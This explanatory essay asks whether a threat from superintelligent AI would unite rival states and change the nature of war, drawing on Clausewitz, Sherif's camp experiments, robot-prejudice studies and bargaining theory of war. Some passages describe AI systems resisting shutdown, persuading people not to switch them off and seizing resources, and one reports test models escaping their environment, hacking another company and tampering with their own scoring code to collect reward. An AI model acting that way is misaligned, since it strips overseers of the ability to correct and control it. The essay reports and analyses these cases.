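# Would a threat from superintelligent AI unite humankind and change the nature of war?

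## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

For more than a century, public figures have suggested that an alien attack would unite the world's nations. In the 2020s, a number of scientists and commentators began to make the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI). They argue, roughly, that an AI able to destroy or subjugate everyone would threaten Washington and Beijing alike, so the two governments, and others with older quarrels, would have a stronger reason to stop fighting one another than to continue. A bolder version of the argument is that the nature of war would also change as a result.

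Historians, psychologists and theorists of war can all help answer this question, because rival groups have often faced a common enemy, though never one of this kind. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different threats in mind when they call AI a common threat, and mean different things by "war" when they expect AI to change it.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following instructions that a person has written out step by step. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on such networks, stresses what follows from this: developers write the learning procedure, and have only a partial idea of what the network has picked up. He made the point to Margaret Hoover of the American programme *Firing Line*, in an interview that Chinese readers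 know from 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). (The site is Guancha in English; the title credits China with a much deeper understanding of AI than the American government has.)

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly all domains, and the paper suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence.

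Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. A system that makes a terrible mistake but stops when an engineer shuts it down is still under control in this sense. Hinton doubts that an emergency switch would help for long against a superintelligence, because a machine far better than any human at persuasion could talk the person holding the switch out of using it.

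The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligent system could act against people without malice. Whatever goal its developer trains it to pursue, the system will almost always get further if it keeps running, if nobody rewrites the goal, and if it has more electricity, computing power and raw material. People want the same resources and can switch the system off, so a system that worked this out would have a reason to push them aside. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that experts' long-term fear is this kind of rivalry over essential resources.

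The reasoning shows that conflict follows if a capable system is designed to pursue its goal without limit, but not whether developers will build such a system. Hinton thinks present methods tend towards such a design, because companies train their systems to be clever and fixated on reward. He thinks another design may be possible, modelled on a mother, who is far more capable than her baby and cares about it more than about herself. GZERO Media (2025) reported the same proposal from him a year earlier. He says hardly anyone is working on it.

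As of late 2026, existing AI systems have alarmed some of the people who make them. In the year's best-known incident, recounted in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, unreleased OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In Hinton's telling, the agents had learned to communicate with one another and went after the code that scored their performance, to collect the reward without properly solving the problem. He considers them well short of superintelligence. He also says that AI now writes almost all the code at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. This matters because if AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones, progress could become very fast. This feedback loop is usually called an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already.

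Forecasts about AI differ by decades, partly because they cover different events. The estimate from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, was an even chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected dates have quickly moved earlier since then. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. Hinton used to think superintelligence was ten or twenty years away, but after talking to people inside the large companies, he thinks it may come within the next few years. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

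On the other side, *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese AI companies, which have less computing power, think runaway progress is a long way off, and that Chinese officials seem to agree. Fei-Fei Li, one of the most prominent AI scientists in the United States, accepts that the technology carries urgent risks but considers the talk of extinction overblown. The investor Michael Burry suspects that progress has slowed and that the laboratories are exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. Hinton, in turn, accuses Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, of opposing a slowdown because he has chips to sell. None of them can check a forecast against a precedent. The spread of forecasts matters as much to the common-enemy argument as the average, because two governments that expect the danger at very different dates do not yet share an enemy in practice.

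Some writers believe that the first state to build a superintelligence and keep it obedient could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in power so large that the state could impose its will on all others. Each of the rival states that superintelligence is supposed to unite might therefore want to own it more than anything else. Students of international relations call the present system anarchic, meaning only that no ruler stands above the states. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence could end that condition either by putting one state on top or by taking the top place itself.

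### War, its nature and its character

Most later argument about what war is starts from *On War*, an unfinished book by the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz, which his widow began to publish in 1832. Clausewitz defined war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do one's will, and he insisted that it continues policy by other means. In other words, war is organised violence for a political purpose. This definition excludes riots, which lack organisation, and gangland killings, which lack a political purpose. It also excludes embargoes, espionage and arms races, which can go on for decades without organised violence. Two states could therefore give up war with each other entirely and remain bitter competitors.

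Military writers distinguish the nature of war from its character. Its nature is whatever makes something war at all, and its character is how people fight in a given period. The character changes with weapons and societies, so fighting in a Greek phalanx has little in common with fighting in the trenches of 1916 or attacking a refinery with drones. Strategists agree that AI will change the character of war, but they disagree about whether anything could change its nature.

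Clausewitz's own account of the nature of war is the trinity, three forces that he found in every war in varying proportions.

The first is hostility, the passion and hatred that make people willing to kill and to bear losses. Americans had argued for two years about staying out of the fighting. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Congress declared war on Japan within a day, with one dissenting vote.

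The second is chance. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, Union soldiers resting in a Maryland field found a copy of General Lee's marching orders wrapped around some cigars. Neither side had planned for this, but it told the Union commander that Lee had split his army, and the battle of Antietam followed within days.

Subordination to policy comes next. It means that a government uses war to get something it wants. In 1991, for example, President George H. W. Bush went to war with Iraq to free Kuwait. He halted the ground offensive after a hundred hours because Kuwait was free, although his forces could have driven further.

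Clausewitz associated hostility mainly with the people, chance with the commander and the army, and policy with the government. He compared a sound theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets and held by no single one. This trinity gives a reasonably sharp test for the bolder claim about AI. If a conflict with a machine lacked hostility, chance or policy, or if the machine's existence removed one of them from conflicts among people, there would be a case for saying that the nature of war had changed, not just its character.

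### From Martians to machines

"Common threat" can mean either a common enemy or a shared danger. A common enemy is an agent with its own aims that threatens two or more rivals at once. A shared danger, such as a disease or an unsafe technology, threatens everybody but has no hostile intent behind it. Over the claim's history, people have switched between the two meanings, often without saying so.

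The philosopher John Dewey repeated somebody's remark that an attack from another planet would be the best way to unite all nations in a speech in New York on 1 October 1917 (Villard, Ishii and colleagues, 1917). He was speaking at a dinner for a Japanese mission under Viscount Kikujiro Ishii, about six months after the United States had entered the First World War on the same side as Japan. "We are the next thing to that at the present time," he went on. Faced with Germany, countries from every continent had formed "what for the time being is nothing less than a world state". Germany was a common enemy in the full sense, but the unity that impressed Dewey was the unity of one side in a war that was killing millions, not an end to people fighting one another.

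Thirty years later Anthony Eden, Britain's wartime foreign secretary, told a rally at the Albert Hall that he sometimes thought people would never get together "until they find someone in Mars to get mad against". Airminded's *Great minds*, a post on a historian's blog, transcribes the line from *The Times*. The remark was an aside in a speech about how closely countries depended on one another. It apparently inspired Bernard Newman's novel *The Flying Saucer* (1948), in which scientists fake the crashes of alien craft and governments respond by settling every dispute from the Middle East to Northern Ireland. The governments unite because they believe in Martians, although none exist. That matters here because many people do not believe in the threat from superintelligent AI.

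Ronald Reagan gave the idea its best-known form. On 4 December 1985 he told pupils at Fallston High School about his private talks with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva the month before. He had asked Gorbachev to think "how easy his task and mine might be" if another species threatened the Earth from space. They would forget their "little local differences" and discover that they were all human beings together (official text, Reagan Library, 1985). He added that he did not suppose anyone could wait for such a threat.

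Reagan returned to this idea at the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987. He said he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" in the face of an alien threat from outside this world. He then asked whether an alien force was not already among us, meaning war and the threat of war. The passage takes up a few lines near the end of a long speech (Reagan Library, 1987). Earlier in the speech, he demanded that the Soviet Union leave Afghanistan, denounced the government of Nicaragua, and welcomed an agreement in principle with Moscow to eliminate an entire class of nuclear weapons. The two rivals were thus reaching a major agreement without an alien threat, while still quarrelling over half a dozen countries. Reagan offered the thought experiment as a moral appeal, and it is weak evidence of what governments would do.

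The argument is easier to make about Martians, because nobody on Earth builds them, owns them or hopes to win a war with their help. That isn't true of a technology, and the later authors deal with this problem in different ways.

Richard Danzig, a former United States Secretary of the Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He addressed it to American defence officials, and its subject is what happens when many militaries adopt AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems at once. Danzig accepted that the United States would keep seeking superiority, but he denied that superiority amounts to security, because deterrence "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". A pathogen or an AI system that a rival released by mistake could do as much harm in America as in the rival's own country. He argued that the United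 States therefore had to help its opponents keep control of their own technology, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, joint emergency plans and treaties. The common threat in his argument is a shared danger with no will of its own, and the militaries that cooperate against it continue to arm against each other.

In May 2026, a few days before a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote about yet another threat. His column, which ran outside America as Oman Observer's *US, China have a common foe. It’s not the USSR* (2026), compared the summit with Richard Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong, which produced a tacit alliance against the Soviet Union. The common foe was now the spread of disorder, he wrote, and the most urgent part of it was the use of AI by small groups. "Two guys in a cave with a laptop", a current AI model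 and a satellite link could, he wrote, attack the vital systems of any society. Friedman did mention the management of a "new AI species", at the end of a list that included climate change, pandemics and migration, but the danger he spelled out was people using AI as a weapon. Two governments can cooperate against that as they do against counterfeiters, and Friedman asked them only to compete and collaborate at the same time.

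Hinton comes closest to making the full claim, since the enemy he has in mind is the machine. He told a seminar of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences around the end of 2024 that countries "will not collaborate" on autonomous weapons, because all the large arms suppliers are making them. He expected them to collaborate on preventing machines from taking over, "because all of the countries don't want that to happen". These quotations come from Shapiro's *Geoffrey Hinton*, which was written with help from ChatGPT, so their wording may not be exact. News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late* reports that he made much the same argument in a speech in Shanghai in July 2025. He again ruled out cooperation on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and fake videos, and proposed a network of institutions to work out how to build a highly intelligent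 AI "that doesn't want to get rid of people". Both times he cited the precedent of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear dangers while remaining enemies.

Reagan thought a shared threat would unite people by making them realize that "we really are all human beings". Hinton appeals to self-interest instead. He argues that even a ruler who cares only about staying in power has reason enough to keep machines from taking that power away, and that this applies to Beijing's leaders as much as to anyone. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, a commentary from the Asia Research Institute, also bases its case for cooperation on a shared instinct for self-preservation. Self-preservation is a more reliable motive than brotherhood, but it would lead governments to cooperate only on this one problem while they otherwise remained rivals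 and kept their weapons.

By the autumn of 2026, Hinton was using the alien comparison himself. "We're making alien beings," he told NDTV, and in October he joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In the *Firing Line* interview a month later, he complained that politicians still did not understand what the threat was. This qualifies his earlier forecast, because a government will not act on an interest it does not know it has.

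Brit's short LessWrong note *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?* draws a less comfortable conclusion from Reagan. It argues that if the great powers must stay on good terms to control AI, they may do so at the expense of other countries, such as Taiwan and Ukraine. The note offers no evidence for this worry, but it distinguishes peace between the strongest states from peace among people in general, which the speeches do not.

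### Two claims and three situations

The claim that people would stop fighting each other is separate from the claim that the nature of war would change, and none of the six men just quoted made the second claim. Either could happen without the other. States might stop fighting one another and fight a machine in a way that Clausewitz would have recognised. Or they might go on fighting one another with automated forces so fast and so independent of human passion that theorists began to doubt whether the old description of war still fitted.

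Both claims also mean different things at different times. As of December 2026, no superintelligence exists, so there is no enemy to fight, only a forecast of one. The states that would have to unite include those whose companies are building it, and they can treat it as a danger to everyone or as a prize for whoever builds it first. Trump took the second view in September, when he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that whoever wins AI wins. Danzig, Friedman and Hinton all made their arguments about the period before superintelligence exists, and they asked for limited cooperation between states that would remain rivals.

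An open conflict with a superintelligence would resemble the situations in Dewey's remark and Reagan's thought experiment. Nobody has observed such a conflict, so every statement about it rests on analogy. Hinton told Hoover that if superintelligent systems are far cleverer than people and want to be rid of them, people are finished. In that case, alliances would have no time to form or to matter. Humankind could unite in a war against an AI only if the AI were strong enough to frighten every government, but weak or slow enough that governments could still do something about it.

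Once the machine is beaten, the survivors no longer have a common enemy. They still have their armies, whatever they have learned about building such machines, and their opinions about which of them lost the most people. Allies tend to have high hopes for this period while they are still fighting. At the dinner in 1917, the host, Oswald Garrison Villard, assured Viscount Ishii that the outcome of the struggle was "certain to make for human fellowship", and the comptroller of New York City said that brothers in war should be brothers in peace. The United States and Japan were at war with each other twenty-four years later.

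## Do rival groups stop fighting when they face a common enemy?

Georg Simmel, a German sociologist, gave the common-enemy argument its modern form in a 1908 essay on conflict. He thought that a fight with outsiders forces the members of a group so close together that they can no longer avoid their disagreements and must either settle them or separate. A war with another country could therefore be a divided state's last chance to overcome its internal quarrels, or it could break the state up.

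Lewis Coser, an American sociologist, turned Simmel's essay into a list of propositions in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). One is that conflict with outsiders makes a group more cohesive. Coser added that the members must already think the group is worth preserving. If they don't, or if they see the threat as somebody else's problem, he expected the group to fall apart.

He treated rivals who join forces against a third party as a separate case. They may have nothing in common except the enemy, so he expected them to form only a temporary coalition against it. Sociologists have mostly tested what happens inside a group, such as a nation at war, but the claim that a threat from superintelligence would unite humankind is about peace between groups. That claim follows from the sociologists' hypothesis only if humankind is already enough of a group to unite against a threat.

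Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed tests from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science of the hypothesis that an outside threat unites a group. He concluded that examples are easy to find but that the hypothesis is not always true. A threat tends to unite people if they already form a group with some agreement among themselves, if it affects all of them, and if they have some chance of dealing with it together. Leaders who can enforce unity on members who feel safe also help. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a later review, links conflict between groups to stronger emotional bonds and more self-sacrifice within each group, but also to more stereotyping of the other side.

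In 1958, Robert Hamblin published an experiment that illustrates why people need some hope of success to stay united. He had groups of three play a modified shuffleboard game, and in some groups he changed the rules partway through so that nothing the players tried would work. Those groups became less united as they kept failing.

Humankind probably does not meet these standards. It has no world government that could enforce unity, and not every government feels threatened. The conditions are also hard to meet at the same time. Joint effort has a better chance before anyone has built a superintelligent AI, but fewer people feel threatened then. It might be hopeless by the time an AI attack had frightened everyone.

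### Sherif's summer camps

The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran the best-known experiments on the subject at three American summer camps between 1949 and 1954. The participants were boys of about eleven or twelve. His researchers posed as camp staff, so the boys did not know they were in an experiment.

At the first camp, in Connecticut, Sherif split 24 boys into the Red Devils and the Bull Dogs and had the groups compete until they were trading insults and throwing food. He then gave them a common enemy by having a team of the best players from both groups play softball against boys from outside the camp. Sherif reported that this drew the groups together for a time. But he disliked this remedy because it joins two groups only by setting both against a third, which makes the conflict larger.

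In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif chose 22 boys for a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They came from similar white, Protestant, middle-class families, and none of them knew each other. They arrived in two groups of eleven, which were kept apart for about a week and named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The groups then competed in a tournament with a trophy, medals and penknives for the winners and nothing for the losers. Within days, the boys were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

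Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help much. Sherif then gave them what he called superordinate goals, which neither group could achieve alone. When the camp's water stopped running, all the boys had to search for the fault. They had to pool their money to hire a film. When a truck that was supposed to fetch their food would not start, both groups pulled it with the rope from their tug-of-war. At the end of the tournament, the Rattlers had made only 6.4 per cent of their friendship choices from the other group, and the Eagles 7.5 per cent. After the joint tasks, the figures were 36.4 and 23.2 per cent, and most of the boys wanted to go home on the same bus.

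The outside softball team was a common enemy, while the broken water supply was closer to a shared danger. Sherif thought that shared tasks did more for peace, but he never compared the two remedies fairly. The softball match was a single event at one camp, and the joint tasks went on for days at another camp five years later. The staff at Robbers Cave also blamed vandals for the water failure, so the boys had a hint of an enemy there too. Each camp had only one pair of groups, and there was no comparison camp, so it is hard to tell how much of the hostility would have faded anyway.

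The camp in between, held at Middle Grove in New York State in 1953, did not go as Sherif planned. Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist and writer, reconstructed it in *The Lost Boys* (2018) from Sherif's archive and interviews with men who had been there as children. Sherif let the boys make friends before he divided them into Panthers and Pythons. His staff then stole clothes, cut down a flag and wrecked a tent, hoping that each group would blame the other. The boys blamed the missing clothes on a laundry mix-up, and the Pythons swore on a Bible that they had not touched the flag. Sherif called off the experiment after the boys helped each other put the tent back up and one of them suggested to the staff that the staff just wanted to see how the campers would react.

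Perry argues that Sherif went to Oklahoma knowing which result he wanted, and changed the design to get it by keeping the two groups apart from the start. In her account, the staff also encouraged the hostility that he presented as the natural outcome of competition. These criticisms weaken his theory of how conflict begins more than his theory of how it ends. Middle Grove may be the most interesting camp for the common-enemy argument, because the boys there found a common opponent in the adults. But they were already friends by then, so the camp can't show that a common opponent united them.

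Later attempts had mixed results. In 1963 the psychologist Lutfy Diab ran a similar camp in Lebanon with 18 boys, mixing Christians and Muslims in each team. He had to stop when serious fighting broke out between the teams, rather than between Christians and Muslims. Twenty years later Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer reported that competition at an English scout camp caused little hostility between boys who knew each other well. Together, the results suggest that people's sense of which group they belong to can change quickly, and that existing friendships matter a good deal.

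### Robots as the outsider

Researchers cannot run an experiment with a superintelligence, so some psychologists have asked whether ordinary machines make human groups seem more alike. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) starts from the idea that people treat outsiders better once they see them as fellow members of a larger group. Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, for example, but unlike robots, both are flesh and blood. The researchers call a feeling of closeness to all other humans panhumanism. In a commentary for general readers, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (Jackson, Gray and Castelo, 2020), they compare the effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which people put aside their differences to fight off aliens.

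In one of six studies, which together included more than 3,000 people, 323 participants read a news article that presented robot workers as either here to stay or a fad. They then said which of four groups, such as immigrants or people of another religion, they would refuse to live near. Those who had read that robots were here to stay named 0.38 groups on average, compared with 0.59 for the others. The difference was only just statistically significant. The study also had no neutral article for comparison, so the article calling robots a fad could have made people more prejudiced.

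Another study asked 599 people to rate members of such groups, on a 100-point scale, as a child's spouse, a boss, a politician, a doctor and a military commander. Half of the participants also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and they rated the human outsiders almost eight points higher than the other half did. Some of this difference may be a contrast effect, since nearly anyone looks more acceptable in these roles when compared with a robot.

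The researchers also had 729 people hand out bonuses in an imaginary community, with about $100 available per person. On average, Black workers received $4.67 less than white workers when everyone in the community was human, and $1.29 less when it also included robots. The gap between Asian and white workers was smaller, and its change was not statistically significant.

In one study, 583 people wrote a few sentences about robot workers, a time they had felt anxious, or their breakfast. Those who wrote about robots identified with roughly one more human group but, contrary to the other results, were no less prejudiced overall. Jackson and colleagues suspected that an absorbing sorting task had eliminated the effect on prejudice. They found it again in a last study of 607 people, for which they recruited extra Black and Hispanic Americans. Pooled across the studies, the effect is small. If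 one randomly picked a person who had been thinking about robots and another who had not, the first would be less prejudiced about 57 times in 100.

Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found nearly the opposite in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), which combines 12 studies and 31,581 people. In American and European survey data from 1986 to 2017, people who thought that automation harmed workers also tended to dislike immigrants more, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*. This held after the researchers controlled for political ideology and for other worries about jobs, such as companies moving work overseas. Surveys like these can't establish which attitude causes the other. In a final experiment, however, participants who were asked whom a company should lay off chose a larger share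 of immigrants when the company was automating tasks than when it was restructuring departments.

Jackson and colleagues also found that, among 37 countries, those that had automated fastest over 42 years had seen a larger rise in open prejudice, partly because of rising unemployment. They suggest that people who think of robots as a new sort of being see other humans as kin, while people who think of robots as a change in the economy see other humans as competitors for the remaining jobs. People who don't realise that a machine took their job may blame a foreigner. *Misattributed blame?*, an article on automation and attitudes to globalisation, points out that trade, immigration and offshoring do not explain most of the affected workers' losses. Castelo said in Vice's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism* that robots "certainly aren't going to get rid of racism altogether".

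Fear of AI could divide people in the same way. A frightened public might blame the machine or the country whose companies built it.

No independent team seems to have exactly replicated the robot studies. The closest work is from China, where Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, found in eight studies that people who felt threatened by robots were less inclined to help others. One experiment, with 400 people, adapted the American team's pair of news articles. Each participant then wrote down the name or initials of somebody inside or outside their own group and answered questions about helping that person. In the preprint, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024), *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, willingness to help an outsider averaged 3.76 after the alarming article and 4.26 after the reassuring one. Willingness to help an insider did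 not change.

The evidence in these eight studies is uneven. One compared the fears of 27,901 Europeans with charitable giving, but it had only one giving figure per country, so the comparison rests on 28 figures, which are strongly related to national wealth. Participants in the experiment with outsiders answered questions about one named person, not about a race or religion. However, the researchers also measured behavior, and found the same pattern when 161 people wrote letters of encouragement to somebody in need.

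Xu and colleagues suggest that robots may bring people together when they are noticeable but not obviously threatening. That would weaken the common-enemy argument, which assumes the effect is strongest when the threat is greatest. They also argue that a shared threat unites people who believe they have the means to deal with it and who suffer from it equally, conditions very close to Stein's. Robots fit both conditions poorly, because they take jobs, and take them from some people before others.

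There are fewer experiments with conversational AI. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, surveyed samples of 806, 886 and 981 people and found that those with more experience of AI identified more with humankind. This is only a correlation, and the paper came out in January 2023, before chatbots had become part of most people's lives. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, ran five experiments with robots and bodiless systems, such as customer-service chatbots. When a machine seemed to have more emotional and social ability, people saw other humans as less human. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* reports that the first experiment, with 195 people, linked a robot that seemed to have these abilities to a greater willingness to mistreat human employees. These findings suggest that machines can make humans seem alike only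 while the machines seem alien. People might not see a superintelligence as an outsider if it talked like a sympathetic friend.

### Climate danger and support for war

Support for war is closer to war itself than prejudice is, and Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues measured it in *Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War* (2012). They relied on terror management theory, which holds that people who have just thought about their own death cling harder to their nation or faith and become more hostile to its rivals. The researchers reminded some American participants of death, and asked them to imagine the effects of either global climate change or a local disaster. Among those reminded of death, imagining the global danger reduced support for war and increased support for peaceful solutions.

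The researchers also tested Palestinian citizens of Israel around the time of the 2009 Gaza war. Thinking about climate change increased their support for peaceful coexistence, but mainly among those who already had a strong sense of common humanity. This is consistent with Coser's argument that an outside threat unites a group only if its members already have some solidarity.

Climate change is a shared danger, so the experiments support Sherif's preference for common problems over common enemies. But the effect depended on reminding people of death. In a project called Many Labs 4, published in 2022, seventeen laboratories failed to repeat a classic experiment from the theory behind that procedure, though they did not test the climate result itself. Outside the laboratory, joining the Paris climate agreement in 2019 did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022.

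### From attitudes to armies

The robot experiments measured what people thought within minutes of reading or writing a few sentences, and did not test whether the effect lasted a week. But a government that gives up a war has to keep to that decision for years, while opponents at home and abroad argue against it.

A real attack would affect people far more than a news article about robots, so a superintelligence might change public opinion by more than these small effects suggest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51 to 90 per cent within about two weeks. Americans already belonged to one country, nearly all of them felt threatened, and they expected the government to be able to respond. But the attacks led some Americans to turn on their neighbours. The FBI recorded 28 hate crimes against Muslims in 2000 and 481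 in 2001.

Even a large change in how rival groups feel about each other may not affect the people who decide whether to fight. At Christmas 1914, British and German soldiers on parts of the Western Front climbed out of their trenches, exchanged gifts and buried their dead together. Their commanders ordered them not to do it again. The soldiers' feelings towards each other had not caused the war, and their new friendliness did not stop it from lasting almost four more years.

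In Clausewitz's terms, all of these studies examine hostility and barely address policy. A government can attack a people it does not hate, either to gain territory or because it fears what a rival will do once the rival is stronger. Economists' laboratory contests, in which allies fight an outsider and then each other, address this problem more closely because players can gain by turning on a partner.

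The adults at Robbers Cave would also have stopped a dangerous fight, and had decided in advance that the water would come back on. States have no one above them to stop a war or ensure that a common threat is overcome. And neither group of boys could have beaten the other by breaking the camp's water supply, but a government may believe that building a superintelligence is the surest way to defeat its rivals.

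## Why would a shared enemy prevent war between rivals, and when would it fail to?

Whether rivals make peace depends on calculation as well as feeling. Political scientists have a theory of that calculation that treats war as a failed negotiation. On this view, if a shared danger makes war more harmful to both rivals, there are more deals that both would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to agree on one, or fail to trust each other to keep it.

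### War as a failed bargain

The standard statement of the theory is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon asked why states fight at all, since war destroys lives and property, and both sides would have been better off agreeing at the start to whatever settlement they reach at the end. Expecting to profit from a war doesn't explain why a government fights, because it would profit more by getting the same thing without one.

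In Fearon's example, two players have to divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so each can expect $30 on average. Neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each of them more is better for both than war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which runs from $30 to $70. Its $40 width equals the combined cost of war to the two players.

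If state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two states *c*A and *c*B as shares of the prize, a peaceful settlement can give A any share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The balance of strength determines where this range lies, and the cost of war determines how wide it is. A weak state can therefore expect a poor deal, but its weakness alone is not a reason for war.

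The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries (Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible exception) and that the states can divide the prize or compensate each other in some other way. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that states could make a deal even over a prize they cannot divide. Two states that both want the whole of a holy city could draw lots for it, with the same odds each would have in a war but without the destruction. But the loser might refuse to hand the city over.

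Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is that each knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed them if they had simply said so, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

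The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them could not be trusted to keep it later. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so each has little reason to trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

Powell thought scholars had paid too much attention to private information as a cause of war. In the late 1930s, British ministers were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more about his aims, they became more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Better information made this war more likely, so ignorance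 can't have been its only cause.

Neither problem makes war certain. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that such problems are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The theory can therefore help us judge whether a common enemy would make war less likely, but it can't predict whether two particular governments would stop fighting.

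### How a machine enemy raises the cost of war

Suppose two equally strong states dispute an oilfield that will yield 100 a year for five years, or 500 in all. For simplicity, they value each year's yield equally. A war would cost each state 10 and give the winner the oilfield for the remaining years. Each state has an even chance of winning, so it expects 250 − 10 = 240 from war. A deal that gives each state at least 240 is at least as good for both as fighting, so one state's share can be anything from 240 to 260, a range of 20.

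If a hostile AI would take advantage of a war between them, fighting exposes each state to an additional expected loss of 40, such as a one-in-ten chance of damage worth 400. Each state's expected losses from fighting now total 50, so each expects only 200 from war. The bargaining range runs from 200 to 300, a width of 100.

The extra room can help governments that misjudge their strength. If both governments believe they have a 55 per cent chance of winning, then without the AI each will insist on at least 265, and they cannot agree because the total of 530 is more than the oilfield is worth. With the AI, each will settle for 225, which makes a deal possible. But if both believe their chance is 70 per cent, each will demand 300 even with the AI, and they again cannot agree.

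The same arithmetic applies to the gunslingers' problem. Without the AI, no deal is safe if attacking first, rather than waiting to be attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 4 percentage points. With the AI, that threshold would be 20 points.

In these calculations, the threat from AI discourages war between the states only to the extent that fighting would increase that threat. If the AI would destroy both states whether or not they fought, it would not make war any worse for them. A machine as unstoppable as the one Hinton fears would therefore give states no extra reason to make peace.

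On the other hand, a small increase in the risk could be enough if leaders value survival far above whatever they are quarrelling about. If a government puts the value of survival at 10,000 on the scale used here, a war that raises the risk of destruction by half a percentage point adds 50 to its expected loss from the war. This is probably the best argument that superintelligence could prevent wars. It works even if the rivals dislike each other as much as ever, as long as they believe fighting would make the machine more likely to win.

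The two states may not fear the AI equally. If only one fears it, war costs that state 50 and its rival 10. The fearful state will then accept anything from 200 to 260, where the range used to start at 240. Peace is easier to reach, but all the added deals are worse for the fearful state than those it would have accepted before. A government that takes the danger seriously therefore has a reason to hide its fear, and its rival can't easily tell whether a government that dismisses the danger is sincere.

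### When one rival is gaining on the other

So far the two states have stayed equally strong. Suppose instead that one is developing a new weapon, and both governments know it will raise that state's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first year. The other state has to choose between fighting now and living with a stronger neighbour.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 250 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of war to each side. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can offer it at most the oilfield's whole output of 100 in the first year. The remaining four years are worth 400, but by then the rising state could expect 0.9 × 400 − *c*, or 360 − *c*, from a war, and it will not accept less than that in a deal. The declining state would therefore get at most 40 + *c* from those four years, and at most 140 + *c* over all five.

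The declining state will therefore fight if 250 − *c* is more than 140 + *c*, that is, if *c* is below 55.

| Cost of war to each state | What the declining state expects from war now | The most it can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no AI) | 240 | 150 | War |
| 50 (AI adds 40) | 200 | 190 | War |
| 60 (AI adds 50) | 190 | 200 | Peace is possible |

The AI that added 40 to the cost of war made the original bargaining range five times as wide, but the states still fight. Both would be better off splitting the oil evenly for five years, which would give each of them 250. The rising state would gladly promise this to avoid a war, but nobody could enforce that promise. In the second year, it could threaten to fight unless it received 310 of the remaining 400.

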